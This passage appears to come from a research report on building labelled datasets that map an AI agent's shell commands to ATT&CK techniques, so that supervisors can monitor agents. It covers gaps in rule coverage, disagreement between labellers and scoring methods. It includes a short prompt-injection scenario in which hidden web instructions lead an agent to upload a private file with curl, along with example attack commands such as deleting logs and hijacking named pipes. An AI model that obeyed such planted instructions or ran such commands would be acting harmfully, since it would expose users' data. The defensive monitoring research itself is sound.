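*TechniqueRAG* (2025), a study of software that labels threat reports, used 10,999 of these sentences for training and 1,768 for testing. The sentences average about 13 words, and each has one label. Other datasets pair each sentence with a fixed question and give the technique and its tactics as the answer. Levi and colleagues made 45,901 instructions from ATT&CK as a whole, including some that map a malicious program's behaviour to the corresponding tactic.

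Repackaging ATT&CK procedure examples as a dataset can introduce errors. One example reads "GoldMax has used scheduled tasks to maintain persistence". A public question-and-answer dataset labels it with execution, persistence and privilege escalation, because it copies every tactic ATT&CK lists for scheduled tasks. The same dataset labels one sentence about registering a new Windows service T1050 and a similar sentence T1543.003. MITRE replaced T1050 with T1543.003 in 2020, so a classifier would have to learn two labels for the same behaviour.

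Giving each sentence only one label also leaves out other correct labels. For example, ATT&CK describes the criminal group FIN6 as using Windows Management Instrumentation, a tool for administering computers, to run PowerShell scripts remotely, but the sentence is labelled only for Windows Management Instrumentation and not for PowerShell. Some sentences also contain the name of their label, such as "APT28 has used pass the hash for lateral movement", which is labelled with the sub-technique *Pass the Hash*.

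Most procedure examples don't show what an attacker typed. For example, ATT&CK assigns the label T1033 to a statement that the malicious program DRATzarus "can obtain a list of users from an infected machine". A classifier can learn from this to associate "list of users" with T1033, which helps it classify threat reports. But an agent issues commands such as `quser` or `who`, which share almost no words with the statement. DRATzarus may not run a shell command, because a program can get the list directly from Windows.

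A large language model may connect `quser` to the sentence, but only by drawing on its earlier training. If asked to turn the sentence into commands, it might produce `net user`, which lists accounts and fits T1087.001 better, or `quser`, which lists logged-in users and fits T1033. The sentence is compatible with both, so copying its label onto the generated command could mislabel the command.

A few procedure examples quote commands. In the entry for the malicious program POWRUNER, `net localgroup administrators`, which lists the members of the administrators group, has the label T1069.001. In a sample of about 180 procedure examples, five quoted commands, and some of those were incomplete, such as `cmd.exe /c del`, which doesn't name a file to delete. If the proportion is similar among the 12,767 sentences in *TechniqueRAG*, they contain a few hundred commands at most, many of them incomplete.

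The literal commands are worth extracting, but there are too few to train a classifier with hundreds of possible labels. TRAM, another dataset that *TechniqueRAG* used, also mixes commands with prose, so anyone using its commands must first separate them out. One entry is a complete `icacls` command that gives every user full access to a folder, and another is only a description of something that "opens cmd.exe on the victim".

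### The three collections compared

The table compares the original collections, before an experimenter adds logs or generated text.

| | Atomic Red Team | Sigma | ATT&CK procedure examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is labelled** | A test with one or more commands | A set of conditions on log events | A sentence about a group or malicious program |
| **Who assigned the label** | The contributor, subject to a maintainer's review | The rule's author, subject to peer review | MITRE's staff and contributors, usually from a published report |
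| **What the label asserts** | The test carries out this technique | The rule is meant to detect this technique or tactic | The group or program used this technique |
| **Benign data** | No sample of ordinary work, only harmless setup and cleanup lines | No events, only filters and notes about expected false alarms | None |

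## Which techniques and platforms have labelled examples

In May 2026, Red Canary's repository page for Atomic Red Team showed a total of 1,790 tests, an average of two or three for each of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in the October 2026 version of ATT&CK. The tests are unevenly distributed, and T1087.001 alone has eleven. Red Canary also publishes a map of ATT&CK that colours every technique with at least one test the same way, regardless of how many tests it has.

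SigmaHQ put its total at "more than 3000" rules in August 2026. In its October 2026 release notes, MITRE counted 178 groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns in Enterprise ATT&CK, but not the procedure examples. *TechniqueRAG* used 12,767 sentences in 2025, which gives a rough idea of how many there are.

None of these totals is broken down by technique, platform or tactic, so the breakdowns below come from older counts and from studies that used part of a collection.

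### Coverage in October 2022

Virkud and colleagues took a snapshot of four rule sets in October 2022 and counted the techniques in their tags. ATT&CK then had 191 techniques for company networks.

| Rule set | Rules tagged with a technique | Distinct techniques | Share of 191 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |

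Sigma's 151 techniques would be 67% of the 227 in the current version. The share today is probably higher, because Sigma has since gained hundreds of rules.

These percentages overstate coverage because a technique counts as covered if it has a single rule, regardless of its sub-techniques. About 15% of the commercial rules have more than one technique tag, and one Splunk rule has six. Virkud and colleagues excluded commercial rules that vendors had marked as deprecated or unfinished but kept such Sigma rules, which may raise Sigma's share a little.

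Coverage is lower for danger detection. When Virkud and colleagues counted only the rules the vendor rated high-risk or above, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. Ratings also varied widely between rules for the same technique.

Coverage by tactic is available for the three commercial rule sets. Sigma followed similar trends.

| Tactic | Techniques with a rule in at least one set | Techniques with a rule in all three |
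|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 |
| Resource development | 2 of 7 (29%) | 0 |
| Initial access | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 |
| Execution | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6 |
| Persistence | 18 of 19 (95%) | 12 |
| Privilege escalation | 12 of 13 (92%) | 11 |
| Defense evasion | 32 of 42 (76%) | 20 |
| Credential access | 13 of 16 (81%) | 6 |
| Discovery | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 |
| Lateral movement | 5 of 9 (56%) | 2 |
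| Collection | 12 of 17 (71%) | 4 |
| Command and control | 11 of 16 (69%) | 3 |
| Exfiltration | 4 of 9 (44%) | 1 |
| Impact | 12 of 13 (92%) | 1 |

MITRE split the defense evasion tactic in April 2026, so that row has no direct equivalent today. The low figure for exfiltration matters more for AI agents, because sending private data out of a system is one of the main things a supervisor would want to catch.

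### Why 53 techniques had no rule

All three commercial rule sets lacked rules for the same 53 of the 191 techniques. Sigma lacked rules for only 40 of the 191, so it covered at least 13 of those 53. Three researchers on the team read ATT&CK's description and detection advice for each of the 53 and agreed on likely reasons for the gap. They worked from the text, so the reasons are informed guesses about the vendors' thinking. A technique could have several reasons, so the numbers below add up to more than 53.

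Some techniques leave little or no trace on the machine the product monitors. Thirteen target other parts of the victim's infrastructure, such as cloud servers, and eight take place on outside platforms, such as social media. Three involve hardware or firmware, and one depends on deceiving a person. These four groups contain at most 25 techniques in total.

A larger group of techniques leaves traces that are hard to turn into a rule. The known detection methods are ineffective for 21 techniques, usually because they would raise too many false alarms. In one of these, T1480 (*Execution Guardrails*), malicious software checks that it is on the intended machine before it acts, which can look like any program gathering system information. Nine techniques have only vague detection advice, and detecting another nine depends on which applications the customer uses. Detecting four others requires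 software that links a chain of events, and three involve removable media such as USB drives.

Vendors may have neglected the two remaining techniques, T1217 (*Browser Information Discovery*) and T1615 (*Group Policy Discovery*). Both should be visible in ordinary logs. Virkud and colleagues suggest that vendors may consider them rare or low-risk, but could not confirm this. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) lists three Sigma rules for T1217, so it was not neglected everywhere.

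A technique can be suitable for a command classifier even if no rule covers it. For example, an atomic test could supply a correctly labelled example of T1480 even if no useful alert exists. T1591, *Gather Victim Org Information*, can consist of reading a company's social media pages, which leaves nothing on the company's own machines. But if an AI agent does the reading, its web requests are in its own log. Rule sets written for victims' machines are therefore a poor source of examples for some behaviour that an agent's supervisor could easily observe.

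### Uneven numbers of examples

Even among the techniques that have rules, a few have most of the data. In the commercial rule sets, 10% to 13% of techniques had exactly one rule, and 30% to 33% had between one and five. If these percentages are shares of all 191 techniques, more than half of the techniques each vendor covered had five rules or fewer. By contrast, Carbon Black had 142 rules, 16% of its rule set, for T1218, the use of trusted system programs such as `regsvr32.exe` to run malicious code. Sigma also had many techniques that each accounted for less than 0.5% of its rules.

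If a classifier is trained on 142 examples of one technique and one of another, never predicting the second barely increases its training error. The single example also can't be used for both training and testing. Giving rare examples more weight in training can help, but it adds no new behaviour to learn from.

Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's failure on techniques with few examples. Suppose a test set has 100 commands that run PowerShell scripts, 100 that schedule a task and 2 that read the Linux password files, and a classifier labels 95, 97 and 0 of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is 192 out of 202, or 95%, and leaving out the two password commands would raise this by only one percentage point. The average of the three techniques' separate accuracies, which gives each technique equal weight, is (95 + 97 + 0) / 3 = 64%.

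If the classifier now gets one of the two rare commands right, that one command raises the per-technique average by 17 points, to 81%. Overall accuracy stays close to 95% either way, so it doesn't show when the classifier fails completely on a technique this rare. A careful experimenter reports both figures, along with the number of test examples for each technique.

Combining rule sets doesn't fix the imbalance, because vendors favour the same techniques and merging the sets would add many examples to techniques that already have plenty. Virkud and colleagues ranked the techniques by their share of each rule set and measured the correlation between rankings, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (identical order). The three commercial rule sets had pairwise correlations between 0.63 and 0.74, and Sigma's ranking also correlated positively with each of them.

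### What remains for a Linux shell agent

Many agents work in a Linux shell, but Sigma has many more rules for Windows. In January 2024, MITRE counted the rules for each technique and sub-technique in several public collections. The table pairs some Windows sub-techniques with their closest equivalents on Linux and similar systems.

| Purpose | Windows sub-technique | Sigma rules | Linux equivalent | Sigma rules |
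|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands | PowerShell | 181 | Unix Shell | 8 |
| Stealing stored credentials | LSASS Memory | 75 | /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow | 0 |
| Scheduling a program | Scheduled Task | 38 | Cron | 6 |
| Deleting logs | Clear Windows Event Logs | 8 | Clear Linux or Mac System Logs | 3 |
| Changing file permissions | Windows permissions | 4 | Linux and Mac permissions | 4 |

Sigma may have had relevant rules even for sub-techniques with a count of zero, because a rule's author may have used only the parent technique's tag. Credential dumping as a whole (T1003) had 23 rules in its own row. Not every rule set favours Windows. Elastic had 18 rules for Unix Shell and 7 for PowerShell, so a dataset of Linux commands might benefit from Elastic's rules as well.

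Atomic Red Team has more examples for Linux, but still few for each label. Lupinacci and colleagues used 347 Linux tests, about a fifth of the library's total in May 2026. Of these, 214 are labelled with a sub-technique and 133 with only a technique. Glexia's *MITRE ATT&CK® techniques for Linux*, a security company's reference page based on MITRE's data, listed 355 techniques and sub-techniques in May 2026. At least eight of the 355 would have no test even if every test had a different label, and the actual number is higher because several Linux tests share the label T1087.001. Recordings of complete attacks are fewer still, because more than half of the runs failed.

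A second study, *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested software that checks an agent's shell commands before they run. Its test set has 549 commands, including 137 from Atomic Red Team written for bash, a common Linux shell. Lupinacci and colleagues counted 347 whole tests rather than individual commands, so the smaller number doesn't mean that fewer examples are available.

The selection also differs. Liu and colleagues collected 1,862 commands from several sources and set aside about 30% for testing, keeping related commands from the same Atomic Red Team file on the same side of the split. The figure of 137 counts only the Atomic Red Team commands in the test set. If Atomic Red Team made up a similar share of the remaining commands, the full pool contained roughly 460 of its commands, but the grouping by file could make this estimate considerably wrong.

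The same test set relies on Atomic Red Team for 137 (62%) of its 220 commands labelled dangerous. All 329 commands labelled safe came from elsewhere, mostly from NL2Bash, a public collection that pairs English descriptions with shell commands. Each of the 137 Atomic Red Team commands also has a technique identifier, but together they can cover at most 39% of the 355 identifiers on Glexia's list.

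### Cloud, containers and the web

Atomic Red Team's cloud coverage started late. The library had three cloud tests when Red Canary added platforms to match ATT&CK's 2021 revision of its cloud and container platforms, and recruited two maintainers to develop tests for them. Red Canary reported in March 2026 that Mitigant, a cloud security company, had based its attack language on the Atomic Red Team format, and that Mitigant's catalogue translates ATT&CK techniques into actions for Amazon's command-line tool. An agent that manages cloud accounts could issue the same kind of command, so the catalogue may be a useful supplement.

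Splunk was often the best source for cloud techniques among the rule sets in MITRE's January 2024 comparison. It had 28 rules for the misuse of cloud accounts, while Sigma had 3 and Elastic had 1. For data theft from cloud storage, Splunk had 6 rules, Elastic 5 and Sigma none. Fewer rules covered containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. None of the rule sets had a rule for scheduling malicious jobs through container management software (T1053.007), and only Sigma had a rule for planting a malicious container image in a victim's registry (T1525).

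Sigma has many rules for detecting web attacks, with 74 for the exploitation of public-facing applications (T1190) and 27 for web shells, which are scripts that let an attacker control a web server. Rules like these match evidence on the server under attack. An agent that sends the malicious request from another machine produces a different record, perhaps a single `curl` command, and the rule may contain nothing that matches it.

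Newer Sigma rules cover activity closer to where coding agents work. SigmaHQ's *Release r2026-01-01* (2026) added a rule for programs run by self-hosted GitHub runners, the machines on which a company builds and tests its code. SigmaHQ's *Release r2026-04-01* (2026) added rules for Linux, macOS and Windows about a compromise of Axios, a popular JavaScript package. An agent could trigger that attack by installing the package during an ordinary task. The Axios rules concern a single incident, so they would provide few examples of package attacks in general.

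### Tool calls and MITRE's ATLAS

The three collections are of little use for classifying actions that an agent takes without a shell, such as calling a tool that sends an email or queries a database. An atomic test runs through a shell or by hand, so the format has no natural place for a call to an agent's email tool. SigmaHQ's list of related projects includes Agent Threat Rules, an open format for detecting threats to AI agents, such as tools with malicious instructions hidden in their descriptions. The Agent Threat Rules software can export rules to the Sigma format, but the project is separate from SigmaHQ's collection.

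The October 2026 version of ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government systems. Tests and rules written before that release won't have the new identifiers unless someone relabels them.

MITRE has a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also called ATLAS but unrelated to the *ATLAS* paper. In autumn 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, and MITRE had recently worked with the security company Zenity to add techniques about AI agents. Each technique has a maturity rating, which shows whether real attackers have used it or researchers have only demonstrated it. The ratings help an experimenter choose which labels to include, but the catalogue doesn't supply the labelled commands.

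ATLAS also labels a different part of an attack than ATT&CK does. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and an agent that reads the page uploads a private file with `curl`. ATLAS has a label for the hidden instructions (prompt injection), and ATT&CK has one for the upload (exfiltration). A classifier that receives only the `curl` command can't tell whether an injection caused it. To use both catalogues, the experimenter would need a record of everything the agent read and did.

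Runnable attacks for ATLAS are at an early stage. In May, MITRE (2026) described a first codebase, which it plans to release publicly and connect to Caldera, its tool for simulating attackers. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, so they are likely to produce labelled malicious prompts before they produce labelled agent commands.

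## Studies of whether labellers agree

A labelled command is a poor test item if a second expert would have labelled it differently. The most direct check would be to give several experts the same commands and compare their answers, but researchers have so far used less direct methods. Virkud and colleagues compared labels that security companies had already assigned to their own detection rules, and a researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg counted how often students chose the wrong technique.

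### Rules for the same threat

To compare companies fairly, Virkud and colleagues needed rules meant to catch the same threat. They compiled 3,920 names of hacking groups, malicious programs and campaigns, and searched for them in the Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic rules. They also used a keyword-extraction program to find more candidate names, and checked the matches by hand. They identified 191 threats, including 49 published software vulnerabilities. At least two companies had rules for 37 of these threats, and all three had rules for nine.

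| | Threats in at least two rule sets | Threats in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Number of threats | 37 | 9 |
| Technique annotations | 296 | 141 |
| Annotations on which the companies agreed | 37 (12.5%) | 4 (2.8%) |

For 19 of the 37 threats, no two companies labelled their rules with any of the same techniques, and the labels matched exactly for only one threat. Splunk's rules for FIN7, a criminal group, were labelled with nine techniques, Elastic's with three and Carbon Black's with two, with no overlap.

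Virkud and colleagues analysed Sigma only for coverage and left it out of this comparison. The comparison is therefore indirect evidence about Sigma's tags, and it does not cover Atomic Red Team or ATT&CK's procedure examples.

The percentages also exaggerate the disagreement, because rules for one threat may detect different behaviour. If one company writes a rule for a group's malicious email attachments and another writes one for its network traffic, the labels should differ. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this. Unequal numbers of labels lower the figures further. Splunk used nine labels for FIN7, but the three companies could have agreed on at most two of them, even if all of Carbon Black's and Elastic's labels had been among the nine. One of the nine threats in all three rule sets is called "ps1", which is also the file extension of PowerShell scripts, so some of those rules may have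 little in common beyond involving such scripts.

### Rules that match the same command

Virkud and colleagues also looked for rules that detect the same behaviour, where different labels are harder to explain away.

| Behaviour detected | One labelling | Another labelling |
|---|---|---|
| `nslookup` with certain query options | Elastic: T1071, *Application Layer Protocol* | Splunk: T1048, *Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol* |
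| Writing text to a named pipe from the Windows command prompt | Elastic and Carbon Black: T1134, *Access Token Manipulation* | Splunk: T1059, *Command and Scripting Interpreter*, and T1543, *Create or Modify System Process* |
| Exploiting the Linux vulnerability CVE-2021-4034 | Carbon Black: T1548, *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism* | Splunk: T1068, *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation*. Elastic: T1068 and T1574, *Hijack Execution Flow* |

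`nslookup` looks up internet names by sending queries to a DNS server, and attackers can hide messages in these queries. Elastic's and Splunk's rules for it list the same command-line options, except for one extra in Splunk's. Elastic files the behaviour under command and control, which would lead an analyst to suspect that somebody was controlling the machine, whereas Splunk files it under exfiltration, which would suggest stolen data. The command-line options don't show which tactic is right.

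The named-pipe case is the cleanest, because one recorded command triggers all three companies' rules:

```
cmd.exe /c echo 4sgryt3436 > \\.\pipe\5erg53
```

Windows programs can exchange data through a channel called a named pipe. An attacker who controls one end can sometimes take on the identity of a more privileged program that connects to the other end. T1134 is the label for taking on that identity. T1059 is the label for using the command prompt, and Splunk presumably added T1543 because attackers often create a system service to make the connection. These labels can all be correct because they describe different parts of the same attack, whereas the `nslookup` labels are more like competing guesses about the attacker's purpose.

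Labels can differ within one company too. Carbon Black had two rules for NotPetya, a destructive malicious program, and both matched programs started by `lsass.exe`. The first matched four known bad programs. The second matched any program not on a list of known false alarms, so it would also match everything the first did. Yet the first rule was labelled only T1547 (*Boot or Logon Autostart Execution*), while the second was labelled both T1547 and T1003 (credential dumping). An experimenter who copied labels from whichever rule fired first could give the same event different labels on different days.

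These cases show that competent people can label the same command differently. Virkud and colleagues picked them as illustrations and did not count how often near-identical rules get different labels, so the cases don't give an error rate.

When Virkud and colleagues showed their results to MITRE, one staff member argued that the inconsistency may not be a problem and that the variety could even be good. The researchers agree when the readers are experienced analysts, because those readers treat a label as one part of an explanation. An analyst who reads "T1134" next to a description of the named-pipe trick can still understand the trick, even though Splunk would have labelled it "T1059". A program that scores a classifier compares only the identifiers, so it would mark one of the two answers wrong.

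### Students labelling attack traces

In *How Hard Is It to Speak ATT&CK?*, Savchenko reports preliminary results from exercises at Erlangen-Nuremberg. Computer science students examined the traces attacks had left on machines, worked out what the attacker had done, and mapped it to ATT&CK. There were 23 participants in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 8 in 2025. They recognised about 80% of the procedures but misclassified about two thirds when mapping them to techniques. If the two thirds refers to the recognised procedures, the students mapped only about 27% of all procedures to the right technique.

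The gap between the two figures suggests that understanding a command and choosing its identifier are separate skills. Savchenko's example is a PowerShell command that lists the network folders a Windows machine uses as drives. The natural label is *Network Share Discovery* (T1135), but the results for discovery techniques also include network connections (T1049), network services (T1046) and accounts (T1087), and a student who knows what the command does can still pick one of these.

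The figures are rough because they come from only 44 students, who probably make more mistakes than the professionals who write atomic tests and Sigma rules. Calling an answer "misclassified" also assumes that each procedure has one correct technique, presumably the one the exercise's designers had in mind. Some of the students' answers may have been as defensible as the two labels for `nslookup`.

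Savchenko's planned follow-up with professionals should help to separate mistakes from reasonable differences in judgement. In FAU's *Study survey*, participants choose a technique for a marked passage in an attack report and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They also say how specific a label needs to be in their work. If experts disagree despite being confident, that would suggest the catalogue is ambiguous, but if they are hesitant, they may only be unfamiliar with the task. The survey has no published results yet, and its sample passage is prose, so even good agreement might not carry over to shell commands.

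### Tagging errors in Sigma rules

Some labels are plain mistakes. In Security Boulevard's *Detection Rules & MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Jordan Camba of the security company SnapAttack corrects the tags of five SigmaHQ rules.

| Rule | Tags | Camba's correction |
|---|---|---|
| *Process Launched Without Image Name* | Defense Evasion, no technique | Add *Masquerading* (T1036) |
| *Activate Suppression of Windows Security Center Notifications* | *Modify Registry* (T1112) | Add *Disable or Modify Tools* (T1562.001) |
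| *Unusual Child Process of dns.exe* | *External Remote Services* (T1133) | Replace with *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (T1190) |
| *PetitPotam Suspicious Kerberos TGT Request* | *Forced Authentication* (T1187) | Replace, probably with *Domain Accounts* (T1078.002) |
| *Potential BlackByte Ransomware Activity* | Four techniques, including *Data Destruction* (T1485) | Remove three and add two |

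The tags on the last two rules seem to describe the whole attack instead of the events that the rules match. PetitPotam forces a Windows server to authenticate itself, and T1187 is the right label for that attack, but the rule detects a step that usually comes afterwards. The BlackByte rule looks for PowerShell commands that weaken a machine's defences, yet two of its tags describe damage to data and networks. An experimenter who copied the tags onto matching commands would repeat the error, and a classifier trained on the result might learn to classify switching off a security tool as data destruction.

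Camba chose the five rules to illustrate mistakes, so they don't show how common mistakes are among more than 3,000 rules. Camba also works for a company that sells help with such mappings. The corrections are one expert's judgement, and Camba qualifies one of them with "probably". Still, the first three corrections are easy to accept from the rules' names alone.

Camba advises rule authors to label only what is directly observable and to prefer fewer techniques to more. Labelling only what is observable would prevent errors like the one in the BlackByte rule. Preferring fewer techniques suits an alert that an analyst will read, but it makes the tags worse as ground truth. A rule author may leave out a technique that applies, and a classifier that correctly names that technique is then marked wrong.

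CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a guide to ATT&CK mapping in 2021. It updated the guide in 2023 with a research centre that MITRE operates, adding coverage of common mapping mistakes and analysts' biases (CISA, 2023). Such guidance may make labels more uniform, but two people who avoid every known mistake can still label `nslookup` differently.

### One command with several possible labels

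The Linux command `rm -rf /var/log/*` deletes the contents of the directory where most system logs are stored. Liu and colleagues list it among the Atomic Red Team commands in their test set and label it *Data Destruction* (T1485). But ATT&CK has long had a narrower entry, *Clear Linux or Mac System Logs* (T1070.002). According to MITRE's *Indicator Removal*, it covers adversaries who clear system logs to hide evidence of an intrusion. Atomic Red Team has a test under T1070.002 called "rm -rf" that deletes system and audit logs, according to cyberbuff's *T1070.002*, a web copy of part of the library. The library may also list the same command under T1485, so Liu and colleagues' label isn't necessarily a copying error.

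The label did not affect Liu and colleagues' results, because they scored their software on whether it blocked dangerous commands. It would matter in a test of technique labelling, and it could be wrong in three ways.

A label is **wrong** if no reasonable reading of the command fits it. T1033 (finding out who is logged in) would be wrong for `rm -rf /var/log/*` whatever the attacker was trying to do. T1485 (data destruction) isn't wrong in this sense, because the command does destroy data.

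A label is **incomplete** if it is correct but another one also applies. Someone who deletes every log on a server may want both to hide an intrusion and to hinder repairs. Labelling this only as T1485 (Data Destruction) would then leave out the attempt to hide the intrusion.

A label **depends on intent** if the command fits several techniques and only the purpose of running it distinguishes them. The table gives three invented sessions that end with the same command.

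| What happened earlier in the session | Label that fits best |
|---|---|
| An intruder installed a hidden login for later use | Clearing system logs |
| An intruder deleted the databases and the backups | Data destruction, perhaps with clearing system logs |
| A user asked an AI agent to free space on a full disk | Neither purpose applies, although the deletion may still do harm |

Lupinacci and colleagues note that assigning a single technique to an action seen in isolation is inherently ambiguous. *LogPrécis* (2023), a study of software that sorts attackers' shell sessions by tactic, gives further examples with `rm`. In one session, the attacker writes a small file and then deletes it, which the software classifies as discovery. In another, the attacker deletes a user's folder of login keys and creates a new one containing the attacker's own key, which the software classifies as persistence.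 In a third, the attacker uses `rm` to clean up while getting a downloaded program to run, which the software classifies as execution. The software produced these labels, so they aren't independent proof, but each is easy to follow from the surrounding commands.

An experimenter can fix a wrong or incomplete label by looking at the command alone, but a label that depends on intent requires the rest of the session. Sometimes even that isn't enough, because an intruder and a careless administrator can type the same commands in the same order. Labellers could instead follow a fixed convention, such as labelling every command by its visible effect and ignoring motives. Under that convention, `rm -rf /var/log/*` would get both labels in all three sessions. Labellers would probably agree more often, but a classifier trained on their labels would learn nothing about what the attacker wanted.

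### When the catalogue changes

A correct label can also go out of date. Version 19 of ATT&CK, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026, split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment and renumbered many techniques. Glexia notes that MITRE revoked T1070.002 and replaced it with T1685.006. The new entry has the same name and, in MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), the same description. Labels for deleting logs therefore appear to disagree between datasets from before and after the release, although the behaviour is the same.

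Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for the company's customers, describes several kinds of change. The easier ones, including mergers and simple replacements such as the one for log deletion, need only a lookup table. In one merger, T1562 (*Impair Defenses*) and two of its sub-techniques, T1562.001 and T1562.006, all became T1685. An experimenter can convert the old labels to T1685 but can't recover the old distinction from the new label. Camba wanted to add T1562.001 to two of the five Sigma rules, so those corrections now need to use T1685 instead.

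Rules under the split tactic are harder to update. Elastic tells customers to decide, rule by rule, whether the behaviour avoids detection (Stealth) or disables a defence (Defense Impairment). A few techniques moved to other tactics, such as Execution or Lateral Movement. If a rule has a technique tag, the technique's new place in the catalogue normally determines the tactic, but somebody has to read and classify any rule tagged only with the old tactic, such as the first in Camba's list. That rule probably belongs under Stealth, which now includes masquerading, if we accept Camba's reading of it.

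Each alert in Elastic's product keeps the labels its rule had when the alert was created, even if the rule's labels later change. The identifier TA0005 used to refer to Defense Evasion and now refers to Stealth, so a search for it can return old alerts for Defense Evasion and new ones for Stealth. Anyone who builds a dataset from stored alerts therefore needs each alert's date as well as its label.

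Copies of the collections can also use different versions of ATT&CK. SigmaHQ converted its rules the day after the release, but cyberbuff's copy of the Atomic Red Team library lists the log-deletion test under the old identifier, T1070.002. Anyone combining the two collections should first check which version of ATT&CK each copy uses and convert the older labels.

Language model training data that end before April 2026 probably contain many examples of T1070.002 and none of T1685.006. If a model trained on such data answers T1070.002 for a log deletion, a test with current labels marks it wrong, even though it identified the behaviour correctly. A fair test converts old identifiers in the model's answers to current ones before scoring. The conversion table needs upkeep, since version 20 followed in October 2026.

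### What label errors do to a score

The effect of wrong labels on a classifier's score is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose each command has exactly one correct label out of *K* possible labels, and the classifier's true accuracy is *a*. Suppose also that a share *e* of the test labels is wrong, that these errors are independent of the classifier's mistakes, and that each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 incorrect ones.

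The classifier gets credit in two situations. In the first, its answer and the test label are both correct, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*). In the second, both are wrong and happen to coincide. The probability that both are wrong is (1 − *a*)*e*, and the chance that the test label is then the same wrong label as the classifier's is 1/(*K* − 1). Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* / (*K* − 1)

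Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, 20% of the test labels are wrong, and the possible labels are all 706 current techniques and sub-techniques. The classifier and the test label are both right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. They give the same wrong label in 0.2 × 0.2 / 705, or about 0.006%, of cases. The measured accuracy is therefore 64.0%, and a flawless classifier would score 80%.

With so many labels, the classifier and the test label rarely give the same wrong answer, so such matches hardly affect the score. Danger detection has only two labels, so whenever both are wrong they must match. The same classifier would then score 0.64 (both right) + 0.04 (both wrong) = 68%.

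Wrong labels also make classifiers look more alike. In the example with 706 labels, a second classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would score 72%. The real difference of 10 points shrinks to 8, so the experimenter needs more test commands to detect it. The better classifier still scores higher on average if the errors are independent and evenly spread.

Calculating the true accuracy from the formula requires knowing *e*, the share of labels that are wrong. Neither the companies' disagreements nor the students' mistakes provide a value of *e* for atomic tests or Sigma rules. A measured accuracy of 64% would mean a true accuracy of about 71% if 10% of the labels were wrong, and about 91% if 30% were, so it could come from either a mediocre classifier or a very good one.

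### How shared conventions inflate a score

The assumption that labelling errors are independent is often wrong, because experimenters usually take training and test labels from the same collection. Its authors' habits then appear in both sets, and the classifier can learn them.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 commands. In 100 of them, an intruder deletes logs to hide a break-in. The best label for these is the one for clearing system logs, but the collection's authors always use T1485. The other 900 commands are labelled correctly. Classifier A has learned to label the log deletions T1485, as the authors do, while classifier B labels them correctly. Both classifiers are right on 720 of the other 900 commands.

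| | Truly correct | Measured as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, follows the habit | 720 (72%) | 820 (82%) |
| Classifier B, labels the deletions correctly | 820 (82%) | 720 (72%) |

The test reverses the ranking. The formula can't predict this because it assumes errors are spread evenly, while here they all assign the same label to one kind of command. More test data from the same collection wouldn't help, since it would have the same pattern of errors.

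A language model can learn such labelling habits without deliberate training if the public collection was in its training data. One check is to test a classifier on a second collection with different authors. If accuracy falls, say from 82% to 60%, unfamiliar commands and different labelling habits may each explain part of the drop. To separate the two, the experimenter can have people who don't know the original labels relabel a sample from each collection under one set of instructions.

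### Scoring against several valid labels

If more than one label is defensible for a command, the experimenter can store them all instead of choosing one. The scoring method then depends on why the command has several valid labels.

When the labels are alternatives, a classifier should get full credit for giving any one of them. For the `nslookup` command, that would be either T1071 or T1048. If 120 of 200 answers match the original labels and another 30 match an alternative, the strict accuracy is 60% and the lenient accuracy is 75%. Reporting both shows how much of the apparent failure comes from ambiguity.

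When several labels apply at once, a complete answer should include all of them. The experimenter can then compute precision and recall for each command. If the labels for the named-pipe command are T1134, T1059 and T1543, and the classifier outputs T1134 and T1059, its precision is 100%, its recall is two thirds and its F1 score is 0.8. If the labels were scored as alternatives, T1059 alone would get full credit, although it is the least informative of the three.

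Accepting too many labels for each command can make a test worthless. T1059 covers the use of command interpreters, so a labeller could defend it for practically every shell command. If it were in every set of accepted labels, a program that always answered "T1059" would score 100% on the lenient measure. The experimenter can leave out labels that fit nearly everything, or at least report the highest score a program could get by always giving the same answer.

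The sets of acceptable labels also have to be written before anyone looks at the classifier's answers. Language models give persuasive reasons for their choices, so an experimenter who reviews the "wrong" answers afterwards will be tempted to accept many of them. Meanwhile, nobody reviews the answers that matched a bad label. It is safer to have two or three people label each command independently, keep every label that at least one of them can justify to the others, and record how many people first chose each one.

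The hit rate at 5 is a substitute that takes less labelling, because each command needs only one recorded label. A classifier that lists both T1071 and T1048 for `nslookup` gets credit whichever company's label the test uses. But a classifier gets no credit for listing five defensible techniques if the one recorded label is wrong or has been revoked, and the measure doesn't help a classifier that gives only one answer.

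## Experiments that predict the technique behind a command

Lupinacci and colleagues built Trace2ATT&CK, a system that uses language models to name the ATT&CK technique behind a record of activity on a Linux machine. They scored it on 347 Atomic Red Team tests, using the tests' labels as the correct answers. The results show how often current models predict the library's labels, and how much of the remaining error comes from the labels or the scoring.

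### From a running test to five ranked techniques

Lupinacci and colleagues ran the tests on an Ubuntu machine while a monitoring tool, Tracee, recorded kernel events, including program starts, file accesses and network connections. The software used these records to build a graph linking each process to the processes it started, the commands it ran, and the files and network addresses it used.

That graph was often too long for a language model, so the software removed the files and addresses, which usually appear in the command's arguments anyway. It also counted repeated commands instead of listing each one. If the result still exceeded 15,000 characters, the software kept only each program's name and options.

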